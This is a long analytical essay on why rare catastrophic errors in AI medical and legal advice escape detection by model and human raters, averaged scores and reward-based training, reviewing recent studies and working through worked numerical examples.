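Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference. In the latter, a model rates all the answers and humans label a random subset. The analyst takes the model's flag rate on all the answers and subtracts the amount by which its rate exceeded the humans' rate on the subset. Chen and colleagues prove that this estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples. A tuned version, which gives unreliable flags less weight, does as well as any method can when the labels are yes or no and the answers humans label are chosen at random.

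For rare errors, that is hardly better than having no model rater. With the numbers from the example and unlimited free model ratings, Chen and colleagues' formulas imply that the tuned version reduces the variance by only 0.6% compared with counting the errors that humans find in their subset. The untuned version makes the variance about a hundred times larger. The model places 80% of the catastrophic errors within 1% of the answers, but physicians who label at random spend only 1% of their time on those answers.

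Having physicians read all 10,079 flagged answers would be far better. It would take about 1,700 hours, compared with 167,000 for all one million answers. The physicians would discard the false alarms and confirm 80 errors, and dividing 80 by the 80% sensitivity would give the correct total of 100.

This removes the problem with specificity, but the developer still has to know the sensitivity. The 20 missed errors are among 989,921 unflagged answers, a rate of about 1 in 50,000. Physicians would have to check about 150,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error.

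A regulator may only want to know whether the error rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that combines a small human-labelled set with a large model-rated one. The test controls the risk of certifying an unsafe model even though the rater's own error rates are uncertain. The paper's example uses 100 human labels, 10,000 model ratings and a limit of 25%. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 and the rater above, the test would have to distinguish a flag rate of 1.0079% from the 1% that a flawless model would produce.

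All these methods also assume that the calibration set matches the answers under test in some respect. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a developer can reuse one calibration across several models only if the rater's chance of flagging an answer depends solely on whether the answer is wrong. Fiedler summarises rater quality by J, the denominator of the correction, which equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. On biology exam questions, one rater had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. When Fiedler compared two models on biology with a shared calibration, the corrected result ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

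Fiedler sensibly recommends checking J before trusting a corrected estimate, but this check is not enough when errors are rare. The rater in the example has a J of 0.79, much higher than most of those Fiedler measured, and its correction still fails.

### A production system with no flags

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared a model rater with human review on a working chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The researchers generated test conversations, and a human analyst read them in full. In the first batch, the analyst found nine recurring problems, of which the model rater had caught two. Across all batches, the rater caught about 18%. In one batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 defects.

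When a rater flags nothing, the apparent rate is zero, and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. The absence of flags can still support an upper bound if the rater's sensitivity is known. At a sensitivity of 20%, no flags in 100 conversations would put the defect rate below about 15%. But the check had caught none of the 23 defects in that batch, so its sensitivity there could have been zero, in which case the absence of flags gave no information about the true rate.

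The model detected more faults than these figures suggest. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of those notes, 114 described a fault in the shopping cart or in how the chatbot confirmed orders. The scoring form had no category for such faults, and the model filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The check that could block a release did not use these scores and failed a conversation only for crashes or for breaking a few fixed rules. The figure of one in five therefore measures the model, the form and the release rule together, and connecting them better might improve it a great deal. Difficult situations were also more common in the test conversations than they would be in ordinary orders.

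### A jury of models

Several different model raters might catch errors that one would miss. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) tested this on medical answers in *No-Harm-Jury*. The model Ministral-14B answered 3,000 questions from medical exams and research abstracts, producing 2,849 usable answers. Five models then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including wrong information, false reassurance and loss of privacy. The system took the median of the five scores for each kind of harm and labeled an answer critical if any median reached 0.4.

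The jury rated 13.4% of the answers as critical on one set of American exam questions, 9.0% on a set of Indian exam questions, and 2.9% on the research abstracts. The jurors scored very differently. Gemma 3 scored social harm at about twice the jury's average, while a model specialised in programming scored wrong information at 0.4 times the average. Ministral, which rated its own answers, was the most lenient of the five jurors.

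No physician labelled any of these answers, so the jury's sensitivity and specificity are unknown, as is the number of critical answers that were dangerous. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge this, and they suspect that one of their worked examples of a critical answer is a false alarm. The jurors' instructions also described scores up to 0.5 as acceptable, although a score of 0.4 was enough to make an answer critical.

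Taking the median of the models' scores limits the effect of one erratic model, but it can also hide a rare danger that only one model detects. If one model detects a lethal drug interaction and scores the answer 1.0, while the other four miss it and score the answer 0.1, the median is 0.1. A developer who cares most about catastrophic errors would do better to send any answer with even one very high score to a physician and accept the extra false alarms.

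### Dangers the text does not reveal

Even a good rater would miss some dangerous answers, and the simplest case is an omission. A rater can spot a wrong dose, but when a warning is missing, every sentence in the answer may still be true. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about AI-drafted legal documents. A lawyer can look up an invented citation, but nothing in the draft points to a controlling precedent it left out, so the lawyer would have to redo the research to find it.

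Model raters are especially likely to miss omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar problem in models that check AI-written clinical notes. The study tested five remedies: changing what the model checked, how it answered, how many votes it had and how the instructions were worded, and letting software rewrite the instructions. None made the model usable for detecting omissions in single notes.

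Omissions may be the main way medical advice goes badly wrong. In the NOHARM benchmark, they made up more than 80% of severe errors. A rubric can help raters catch an omission, but only if the rubric's author foresaw it.

In other cases the danger depends on something the user didn't mention. Taking ibuprofen is reasonable advice for most adults with a sore knee, but it can cause serious bleeding in someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin. If the user never mentioned warfarin, the rater has no way to know about it. The rater could mark the answer down for not asking about other medicines, but nearly every short answer fails to ask about something, so a rater who did this consistently would flag a large share of harmless answers.

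Sometimes the user did mention the fact, but several messages earlier. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test conversations, a customer with an order already in the cart said they had a dairy allergy and asked the chatbot to go ahead with the order anyway. The model rater classified the problem as a brand voice issue. A rater who saw only the final reply would see an ordinary order confirmation.

Some errors are obvious only to the right specialist. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she takes methotrexate and has a bladder infection, and it suggests trimethoprim, a common antibiotic. A pharmacist or rheumatologist would recognise that the two drugs together can shut down the bone marrow. A dermatologist or surgeon rating a few hundred mixed questions might not. In law, *From Process to Evidence* cites a New York judge who said a typical fault of AI-generated filings is that they ignore the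 appellate decisions that bind the court in question. A competent lawyer from another state could easily miss that.

Finally, fluent wording can hide an error that the rater is able to recognise. Readers often judge how careful and competent a writer is by the quality of the prose, but chatbots write wrong answers as smoothly as right ones. It is hard to say how many errors raters miss because of this, since most studies of what professionals miss have not varied the quality of the writing.

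### How often professionals catch planted errors

The most direct measurement comes from primary care. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. The average physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one dealt with all four. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

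*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* notes that these physicians caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and factual errors. The particular difficulty with catching omissions may therefore be specific to model raters, while humans miss both kinds of error.

The study was small, with only twenty physicians and four errors. The physicians were also trying to answer patients, and a rater whose only job is to find mistakes would probably do better. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error, a far higher share than any rater of a modern chatbot would see. If raters caught only a third of errors, 30,000 answers with no confirmed error would rule out only error rates above about 1 in 3,300. The developer would need 90,000 such answers to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000.

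There seems to be no comparable experiment with lawyers. The evidence comes from mistakes discovered later, which show that review can fail but not how often. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an appeal in which neither the lawyer who filed invented cases nor the trial court caught them. The trial court relied on them in its order, which a higher court vacated. The same paper cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries in which 1.47% contained invented content and 3.45% contained omissions. It considers these rates low enough that a reader who checks one item at a time would miss the problem.

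### The low-prevalence effect

Raters may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background, a rough imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

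Later experiments have mostly confirmed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a luggage study described in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, people missed about 20% of threats when threats were common and 40% when they were rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined millions of searches from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain some of the gap.

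Even radiologists miss an estimated 20% to 30% of cancers in breast screening. Wolfe's account in Scientific American suggests that about half of those misses might happen because cancers are rare, rather than because the image was poor or the radiologist was careless.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. Another is that they become more reluctant to report a target. This fits what Cox (2026) observed in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, that false alarms usually fall along with correct detections. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of displays and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. Some misses are only slips of the hand, since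 people in another experiment caught their mistakes when they could correct their last response.

This effect means that a human rater's sensitivity depends on how common dangerous answers are, which matters to anyone estimating p. A developer who measures sensitivity on a calibration set in which half of the answers are dangerous will probably overestimate it. With the numbers from 2005, the calibration set would suggest a sensitivity of 93%, while the true figure at a rate of 1 in 100 would be 70%. Dividing the confirmed errors by 93% would then give an estimate about a quarter too low.

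Catastrophic errors may also be far rarer than the targets in these experiments. If 1 in 10,000 answers contained a catastrophic error, a physician who rated answers full time would encounter about one a year.

Nobody appears to have tested whether the prevalence effect seen in visual search also occurs in people rating AI answers, by varying how often the answers are dangerous. The effect may be weaker for raters, because they read a text from beginning to end instead of scanning a picture, and they find minor faults often enough to stay alert. But long hours of good answers seem likely to dull their attention in much the same way, and raters who are busy with minor faults may not be looking for dangerous ones.

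The experiment would be fairly easy to run. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a version for a model reviewer, in which researchers put wrong figures into AI-written financial briefs at controlled rates and counted the source lines the reviewer looked up. The paper notes that this isn't direct evidence about people.

### Second readers and planted test cases

The obvious remedy for a missed error is a second rater. The table shows how two raters would judge the million answers above if each had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and their mistakes were independent.

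| Rule | Catastrophic errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 80 of 100 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Flag if either rater objects | 96 of 100 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Flag only if both object | 64 of 100 | 100 | 39% |

It is optimistic to assume that two raters miss errors independently. If they lose concentration at different moments, each will catch errors the other misses. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people separately labelled 80 conversations and disagreed on eight, and in seven of those one of them caught a real defect that the other missed. But if the text omits the danger, or only a rheumatologist would recognise it, a second general physician will probably miss it too. A second reader with different knowledge, or with access to the patient's record, should catch more than a second reader of the same kind.

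*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and one in which it did not. Several other remedies failed, including a forced delay before answering, video recording of the searchers, and live feedback on which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

Another experiment removed the effect by asking people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. A rater of AI answers could name the most dangerous sentence in every answer. However, the effect returned when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target.

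Planted test cases have worked better. Airports insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images and tell screeners at once when they spot one. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays, and mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained it, each followed by feedback. The students detected more of the real targets, and false alarms hardly changed. In a later experiment with two target letters, the detection rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

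An earlier version of the method, which presented the extra targets in a single burst, also improved detection but raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That could be a problem for a rater of AI answers, because each drop of 0.1 percentage points in specificity adds 1,000 false alarms per million answers.

Planted errors also let a developer measure sensitivity without waiting for real ones. If raters catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their sensitivity to errors of that kind is about 80%, give or take 8 points. The estimate applies to real errors only if the planted ones are about as hard to spot. People tend to invent errors that are easy to recognise, so the estimate will often be too high.

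The benefit to raters is similarly limited. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of the two letters, participants got no better at detecting the other. A developer who plants tenfold overdoses should expect raters to get better at catching overdoses, but perhaps no better at noticing that an answer about chest pain doesn't mention an ambulance.

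## How average scores hide rare catastrophes

An average score can hide a catastrophic error even when the error is in the sample and the rater recognises it and gives it the lowest possible score. If 9,999 answers score 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 and one lethal answer scores 1, the mean is 4.49965, which rounds to 4.50. The lethal answer lowers the mean by only 0.00035.

A developer who compared this model with one that never makes such errors would need an enormous sample to notice the difference. The standard formula for comparing two means, again with 80% power and a 5% significance level, is:

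n per model ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores across answers, and d is the difference between the means. If σ is 0.7, detecting a difference of 0.00035 takes about 63 million ratings per model.

If the rater only marked each answer as catastrophic or not, about 78,000 answers per model would be enough to tell the two models apart. Over that many answers, the first model would make about eight catastrophic errors and the second would make none. Comparing mean scores would take 800 times as many ratings, because the errors change the mean very little compared with the ordinary variation between 4s and 5s.

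### Rating scales with a floor

Average scores hide rare catastrophes because the worst score on a rating scale is only a few points below the best. On a scale from 1 to 5, a lethal answer that scores 1 instead of 4.5 lowers the total by 3.5 points, and improving seven other answers from 4.5 to 5 offsets the loss. Errors that occur at rate p cannot move the mean by more than p times the width of the scale. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000 on this scale, that limit is 0.0004 points.

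Harm has no such limit. Suppose 9,999 good answers are each worth one unit of benefit and one lethal answer does 100,000 units of harm. The total is −90,001, or about nine units of net harm per answer. A model with a mean score of 4.49965 would then be doing far more harm than good. The 100,000 is hypothetical, but any harm above 9,999 units gives a negative total.

A developer could stretch the scale so that a lethal answer scores −100,000. The mean would then drop clearly, from 4.5 to about −5.5. But the result would depend almost entirely on how many lethal answers the sample contained. About 37% of random samples of 10,000 answers would contain none and score 4.5, while 26% would contain two or more and score −15.5 or worse. Telling the two models apart would again take about 78,000 answers per model, so stretching the scale makes lethal answers visible in the mean but does not reduce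 the number of answers that raters must check.

Rubrics can hide a failure inside a single answer in much the same way. If a rubric has ten criteria with equal points, an answer that meets nine of them scores 90%, whether the one it misses concerns a side effect or a safe dose. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) call this constraint neglect, where good results on some criteria make up for a critical failure on another. A rubric's author can give the safe dose more points, but an answer that meets every other criterion may still get a respectable score.

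### The lowest of several answers

One alternative to the mean is worst-at-k. A developer asks the model each question k times, keeps the lowest score for each question, and averages those scores. OpenAI used this measure in HealthBench, which it released in May 2025 and later followed with HealthBench Professional.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 doctors from 60 countries. The benchmark contains 5,000 medical conversations in 49 languages and about 48,000 scoring criteria. GPT-4.1 applies the criteria, and it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.60, compared with 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that performance fell by a third in the worst case, and that models remained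 unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) tested models on 60 clinical cases, with each model answering every case ten times. When only the worst of the ten answers counted, the most reliable model, a medical system called MedGPT, lost about a third of its score. Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B lost two thirds, and Claude 3.7 scored below 0.1.

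These results about older models are useful because a patient usually asks a question once and may get the worst of the ten answers instead of the typical one. But the test measures only variation common enough to appear in ten attempts. An error that occurs once in 10,000 answers would have had only a 6% chance of appearing anywhere in a model's 600 answers.

HealthBench used values of k up to 16. With k = 16, a catastrophic error that occurs once in 10,000 answers would appear in about 0.16% of sets of 16 answers. Sixteen answers to each of HealthBench's 5,000 questions would make 80,000 answers, with about eight such errors among them. But worst-at-k averages the lowest scores across all the questions. If each of the eight errors reduced the lowest score for its question from 0.4 to 0, the average would fall by 0.00064.

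A worst-at-k score, the lowest of k scores, also reflects the rater's mistakes. Suppose every answer deserves a 4.5, but the rater's scores are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest of 16 scores will then average about 4.0, even though the answers are equally good. Some of the drop in any worst-at-k result may therefore come from the rater.

Asking the same question repeatedly is most useful when the risk is concentrated in a few questions. If a model gives a lethal answer half the time to one question in 5,000 and never to the others, its overall error rate is 1 in 10,000, but 16 attempts at that question will almost certainly expose the problem. A developer will find it by reading the lowest-scoring answers, but probably not by looking only at the average score.

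This assumes that the lethal answer gets a low score. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) criticises HealthBench for deducting points only for unsafe statements that clinicians had listed in advance for that question. The paper argues that there are essentially limitless ways to give bad medical advice, so the benchmark misses most of them. An error that clinicians had not listed could leave the score nearly unchanged, however many times the developer asked the question.

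Models have improved a great deal since these tests, but newer results are often averages too. *InclusionMed* (2026) gives HealthBench Professional scores for ten leading models, including GPT-6 Astra. Their scores on medical safety criteria ranged from 59.4 to 81.7, with a median of 72.6. The best model fell about 18 points short of a full score, and the average does not show how serious its failures were.

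### The average of the worst cases

Banks and insurers have long had to deal with rare, large losses, and one of their standard tools is conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is the average of the worst share of outcomes. For scores on which low is bad, one chooses a share α, finds the score that cuts off the lowest α of all answers, and averages the scores at or below it:

CVaR(α) = average of all scores in the lowest share α

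With α = 100%, this is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks, the measure pays more attention to the worst answers.

CVaR, the average score of the worst answers, is often calculated over the worst 5%, which is 500 answers out of 10,000. If 499 of them are mediocre and score 3, and one is lethal and scores 1, the CVaR is 2.996 instead of 3. This drop of 0.004 is 11 times larger than the drop in the mean, but still tiny. Even if scores within this group had a standard deviation of only 0.3, detecting the drop would take at least 1.8 million answers per model.

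Estimating CVaR reliably with a smaller α requires more ratings. With α = 0.01%, the CVaR of 10,000 answers is the score of the single worst one, which is too unstable to rely on. To average 100 answers from that tail, the developer would have to rate 1 million, the same number needed to estimate p with a 10% relative standard error. A smaller α also doesn't help if raters give the lowest score, 1, to both useless and lethal answers, because a tail full of either has the same CVaR.

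There is also no universally accepted way to choose α in any field that uses CVaR, according to Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. Energy researchers often try values from 10% down to 1%, but even 1% is far above the rate of the errors at issue here.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used CVaR to compare 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. They studied social harm, not medical or legal advice. Three models scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, and the researchers combined these four scores into one between 0 and 1. Their main measure covers the worst 5% of prompts for each model, or about 45 prompts.

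In the worst 5% of prompts, ten of the 11 models averaged between 0.96 and 0.998 on the combined score, so close to its limit of 1 that the score barely distinguished them. Abhishek and colleagues therefore took the negative natural logarithm of the distance to 1, which turns 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9. This spreads the models out, but the differences are only as informative as the raters' ability to tell 0.99 from 0.999. The researchers sensibly treat the results as relative rankings and do not claim to measure real-world harm.

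They also write that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their table of the 11 models contains no such pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have the closest averages, at 0.45 and 0.46, and their tail scores are 3.8 and 3.5. Ranking the models by CVaR instead of the mean swaps those two and leaves the other nine in place.

Agreement between the mean and the 5% tail is not very surprising, because one prompt in 20 is common enough to shape the mean. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest risk on both measures, the worst 5% of prompts account for about half of the mean. When the tail contributes this much, the mean already contains most of the information about it. But errors that occur once in 10,000 answers could go undetected by both measures, even if the two agreed perfectly.

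### Severity weights

A severity-weighted score addresses the problem more directly by counting worse errors more heavily, as the formula for expected harm does. If a lethal error has a large enough weight, no number of pleasant answers will hide it. But someone has to justify the weights, and the choice of weights can change which model looks safer.

Suppose an old model makes 10 catastrophic errors and 1,000 moderate ones per million answers, while its successor makes 5 and 3,000. If a moderate error has a weight of 1 and a catastrophic error has a weight of W, the totals are:

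old model: 10W + 1,000

new model: 5W + 3,000

The new model is safer if W is above 400, and the old one is safer if W is below 400.

Counting lost time is one way to defend a weight. Someone who dies 30 years early loses about 11,000 days. If the victim of a moderate error loses a week, W is about 1,600 and the new model is safer, but if the victim loses a month, W is about 365 and the old model is safer. This method also counts a day of illness as a day of life lost, which overstates the harm of most illnesses, and it doesn't cover harms such as an eviction or a missed appeal deadline. A developer would do better to publish the two counts and the break-even weight than a single total.

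Weights can also be attached to the wrong thing. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a risk-sensitive hallucination score for medical advice. It searches an answer for risky kinds of wording, such as instructions to start or stop a drug, doses, and advice about emergency care. Each phrase has a weight that Doshi set by hand, and the score is:

score = (sum of the weights of the phrases found) / (1 + ln(1 + length of the answer))

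Doshi tested three small, older models from the FLAN-T5 family on 200 artificial patient questions. The largest gave treatment instructions in 31% of its answers and urgent advice in 33.5%, compared with 13.5% and 0.5% for the smallest. The score therefore reflected a real difference in how often the models gave advice that people can act on.

Doshi is clear that the score does not measure whether the advice was right. "Go to the emergency room" raises the score even when the user has chest pain and should go. Telling a patient to take methotrexate once a week is as much a dosing instruction as telling them to take it once a day, though only the second could kill them. The formula also gives the same dangerous sentence a score about a third lower in a 500-word answer than in a 50-word one. The score might help a developer decide which answers a physician should read, but it cannot be used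 to count catastrophic errors.

### Calibration and severe cases

After raters have scored answers for severity, a developer still has to choose a cut-off for severe cases and decide how far to trust the raters. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Johannesburg, shows how much these choices can matter. The researchers gave ten models the records of real patients at a large public hospital. Pairs of specialists worked out reference diagnoses for 300 cases. A jury of three models then compared every AI diagnosis with the specialists' and scored it from 1 to 5 on several scales. On the patient safety scale, 1 meant that critical harm was likely and 2 meant that major harm was probable.

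On the jury's raw scores, between 10% and 18% of each model's cases fell below 2, the cut-off for a severe safety risk, as did 22% of the hospital's diagnoses. But the jury was about one point stricter than the specialists who had scored a sample of the diagnoses. The researchers used the specialists' scores to calibrate the jury and moved the cut-off to 2.5. The share of severe cases then fell to between 0% and 2% for every model. For GPT-5.1, severe cases dropped from 29 out of 288 to one.

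Calibration raised the scores by about one point, while the cut-off rose by only half a point, so the test for a severe case became stricter. Calibration also squeezed the scores together because the maximum stayed at 5. The gap between the best and worst results shrank from 29% to 13%.

Isotonic regression, the calibration method, can also remove severe cases. Roughly speaking, it replaces a jury score with the average score that specialists gave to similar cases. Suppose specialists would give a 1, meaning potentially fatal, to a third of the cases with a certain jury score, and a 4 to the rest. Calibration would turn all of them into 3s, the average. It would get the mean right, but the potentially fatal cases would disappear from the count.

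It is also unclear which score the cut-off applies to. In the text of the study it is the patient safety score, but in the caption to the results it is a composite in which safety counts for only 40%. A diagnosis that scored 1 for safety and 3 for everything else would get a composite score of 2.2, which is above the raw cut-off of 2 even though the error could be fatal.

The raw figures can't be taken as the true ones, because some of the diagnoses that looked dangerous were probably correct. In 20 cases where the models and the specialists disagreed most, more senior doctors made a fresh diagnosis, and nine of the ten models then scored higher than the original specialists. Bassett and colleagues make a good case that the models were better on average than the hospital's routine diagnoses, but how often the models put a patient in serious danger is much less certain. The number of 1s and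 2s the specialists gave in the cases they scored directly would be better evidence on that than either set of jury scores.

### Ratings as a training signal

When developers train a model on ratings, dilution affects how it behaves as well as how it scores. The standard method adjusts a model to maximise its average reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as:

objective = average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

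Suppose the reward is a score from 1 to 5, and a change in the model's style raises the score of every ordinary answer by 0.001 but doubles the catastrophic-error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If a catastrophic answer scores 3.5 points lower than an ordinary one, the better style raises the average reward by about 0.001 and the extra errors lower it by 0.00035. Training will tend to favour the change, although it doubles the number of people who receive a potentially lethal answer.

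Many developers train a reward model, which predicts raters' preferences, on comparisons between answers instead of scores. A comparison records which answer won but not by how much, so a good answer gets one win whether the answer it beat was clumsy or lethal.

The usual formula for turning comparisons into rewards, the Bradley–Terry model, recovers some of the difference from how consistently raters choose:

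P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If raters prefer the good answer to the clumsy one 99% of the time, the gap in reward is 4.6. If they prefer it to the lethal one 99.99% of the time, the gap is 9.2. An answer that might be 100,000 times as harmful therefore gets a penalty only twice as large. The penalty depends on how reliably raters recognise that an answer is worse, not on how much harm it does.

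The reward model can even learn to penalise a lethal answer less than a clumsy one. Suppose raters miss the lethal error one time in five and then choose between the good and lethal answers at random. They will prefer the good answer 90% of the time, which gives a reward gap of only 2.2, less than half the gap for the clumsy answer.

Comparing whole models by their win rates has a similar problem. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) points out that an average win rate cannot distinguish a model that occasionally produces a catastrophe from one that never does. If a model wins 60% of its comparisons, losing one more in every 10,000 lowers its win rate to 59.99%.

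Rare errors are also hard to train away because the model seldom makes them during training. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, explain that standard training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces it. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad answers and so receives fewer corrections. They showed this with a very small model completing the phrase "This man is a". Standard methods quickly made offensive completions less likely, but further training hardly helped.

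### Training on the worst answers

Researchers have tried several ways to give bad outcomes more weight in training. Montero and colleagues at Apple changed how the scores on different criteria are combined within a single answer. They replaced the average with a soft minimum, which stays close to the average when the scores are similar and moves towards the lowest when they differ. Suppose nine criteria have a standardised score of 1 and the tenth has −3. The average is 0.6, which looks fine, but the soft minimum is −1.85 at the strongest setting they used in medical training.

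They trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on medical questions. At that size, the best HealthBench score was 0.254, compared with 0.207 for a similar method that averages the criteria. By the end of training, the gap was wider, with scores of 0.217 and 0.042. This is a clear improvement, but only in the average over 5,000 questions. The method stops an answer's strengths from making up for one serious failure, but it does not search for rare bad answers. It may also magnify an unreliable rater's errors, because it concentrates on whichever criterion scores lowest.

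Liu and colleagues used CVaR to train on the worst answers to each prompt. Their model accepts a setting for how much of the tail to focus on, so a medical service could be more cautious than a tool for writing stories. In a test of harmful answers, where higher scores are safer, their method scored 8.5 on the worst 20% of answers, while an earlier method trained on nearly all of the distribution scored 5.6. On the worst 80%, the scores were 9.2 and 8.7, so most of the benefit was in the tail.

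But the narrowest tail in their main training runs was the worst 10% of answers. An error that occurs once in 10,000 answers would make up one in 1,000 of that group, so it would still be heavily diluted. The researchers also used other models to score the answers, and their main results come from a model with only 70 million parameters, although they also tested models with up to 8 billion.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) try to control the whole distribution of harm. Ideally, the new model would be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. This condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, would rule out a model that improves on average while its disasters become more common. The researchers report answers that were less harmful than those from earlier methods and about as helpful.

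The condition is too strict to use directly in training, so Chittepu and colleagues relax it. They rank each model's answers from least to most harmful and add up the new model's improvements at each position. An improvement limited to the worst 0.01% of answers adds one ten-thousandth of its size to the total. The total also leaves out positions where the new model is worse, so a model could meet the relaxed condition through many small improvements while its worst answers became more dangerous. A developer can give the worst positions extra weight, but has to estimate them from samples, and a few thousand answers contain almost no information about the worst one in 10,000.

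Horwitz and colleagues use comparisons between answers to train a model to maximise a measure that counts bad losses more heavily than the average win rate does. They report better safety results with no significant loss in the ordinary win rate. This suggests that guarding against the worst outcomes need not make a model worse at everything else. But the comparisons still don't distinguish a lethal losing answer from a clumsy one unless the raters' choices carry some extra information about harm.

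Zhao and colleagues' method comes closest to addressing rare errors. They train a second model to produce the bad answers that the first model might still give, then lower the probability of those answers in the first model. This way, training does not depend on the first model happening to produce those answers itself. In tests on models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, the method gave a better trade-off between average reward and the share of bad outputs than standard training, even though the first model received half as many updates.

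Zhao and colleagues cite one-in-a-million failures as a motivation, but their experiments do not measure failures that rare. They tested each version of the smaller model on 50,000 outputs and each version of the larger one on 10,000. An error that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would appear about five times in the first test and about once in the second. A one-in-a-million error would probably appear in neither. None of the other experiments shows a reduction in errors even as rare as 1 in 10,000 in realistic medical or legal advice.

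A larger experiment could fix the sample size, since models can easily generate millions of answers. Relying on a reward model to identify bad answers is a harder problem. The second model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores poorly, such as insults and obvious nonsense. If the reward model gives a high score to a polite, well-organised answer that recommends taking methotrexate every day, training won't steer the second model towards answers like it.

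## What tests of medical and legal advice measure

Published tests often find that 5% or more of AI answers to medical questions are unsafe, which is at least 500 times the illustrative catastrophic-error rate of 1 in 10,000. The two figures measure different things, so a high rate of unsafe answers in tests is compatible with a low rate of catastrophic errors in real use.

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, physicians asked GPT-4o what to do if a child is constipated. It suggested water or a little diluted fruit juice for a baby. According to the paper, babies under six months should not have water, and the worst possible outcome of this advice is infant death.

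### From question to injury

Before that answer can injure anyone, the child has to be under six months old, the model has to recommend water anyway, the parent has to give it, and the baby has to become seriously ill. In general:

P(injury) = P(danger) × P(error | danger) × P(user acts | error) × P(harm | user acts)

The vertical bar means "given", so each probability applies only to cases that have passed the links before it.

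Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten parents who ask this question has a baby under six months, and that the model recommends water in half of its answers. One in five parents of such babies who get that advice gives enough water to risk serious illness, and one in 100 of their babies becomes seriously ill. A cautious rater who cannot see the child's age would mark 50% of the answers unsafe. Only 5% of the answers would be catastrophic errors, because the other children whose parents were advised to give water are old enough to drink it. One answer in 10,000 would lead to serious illness.

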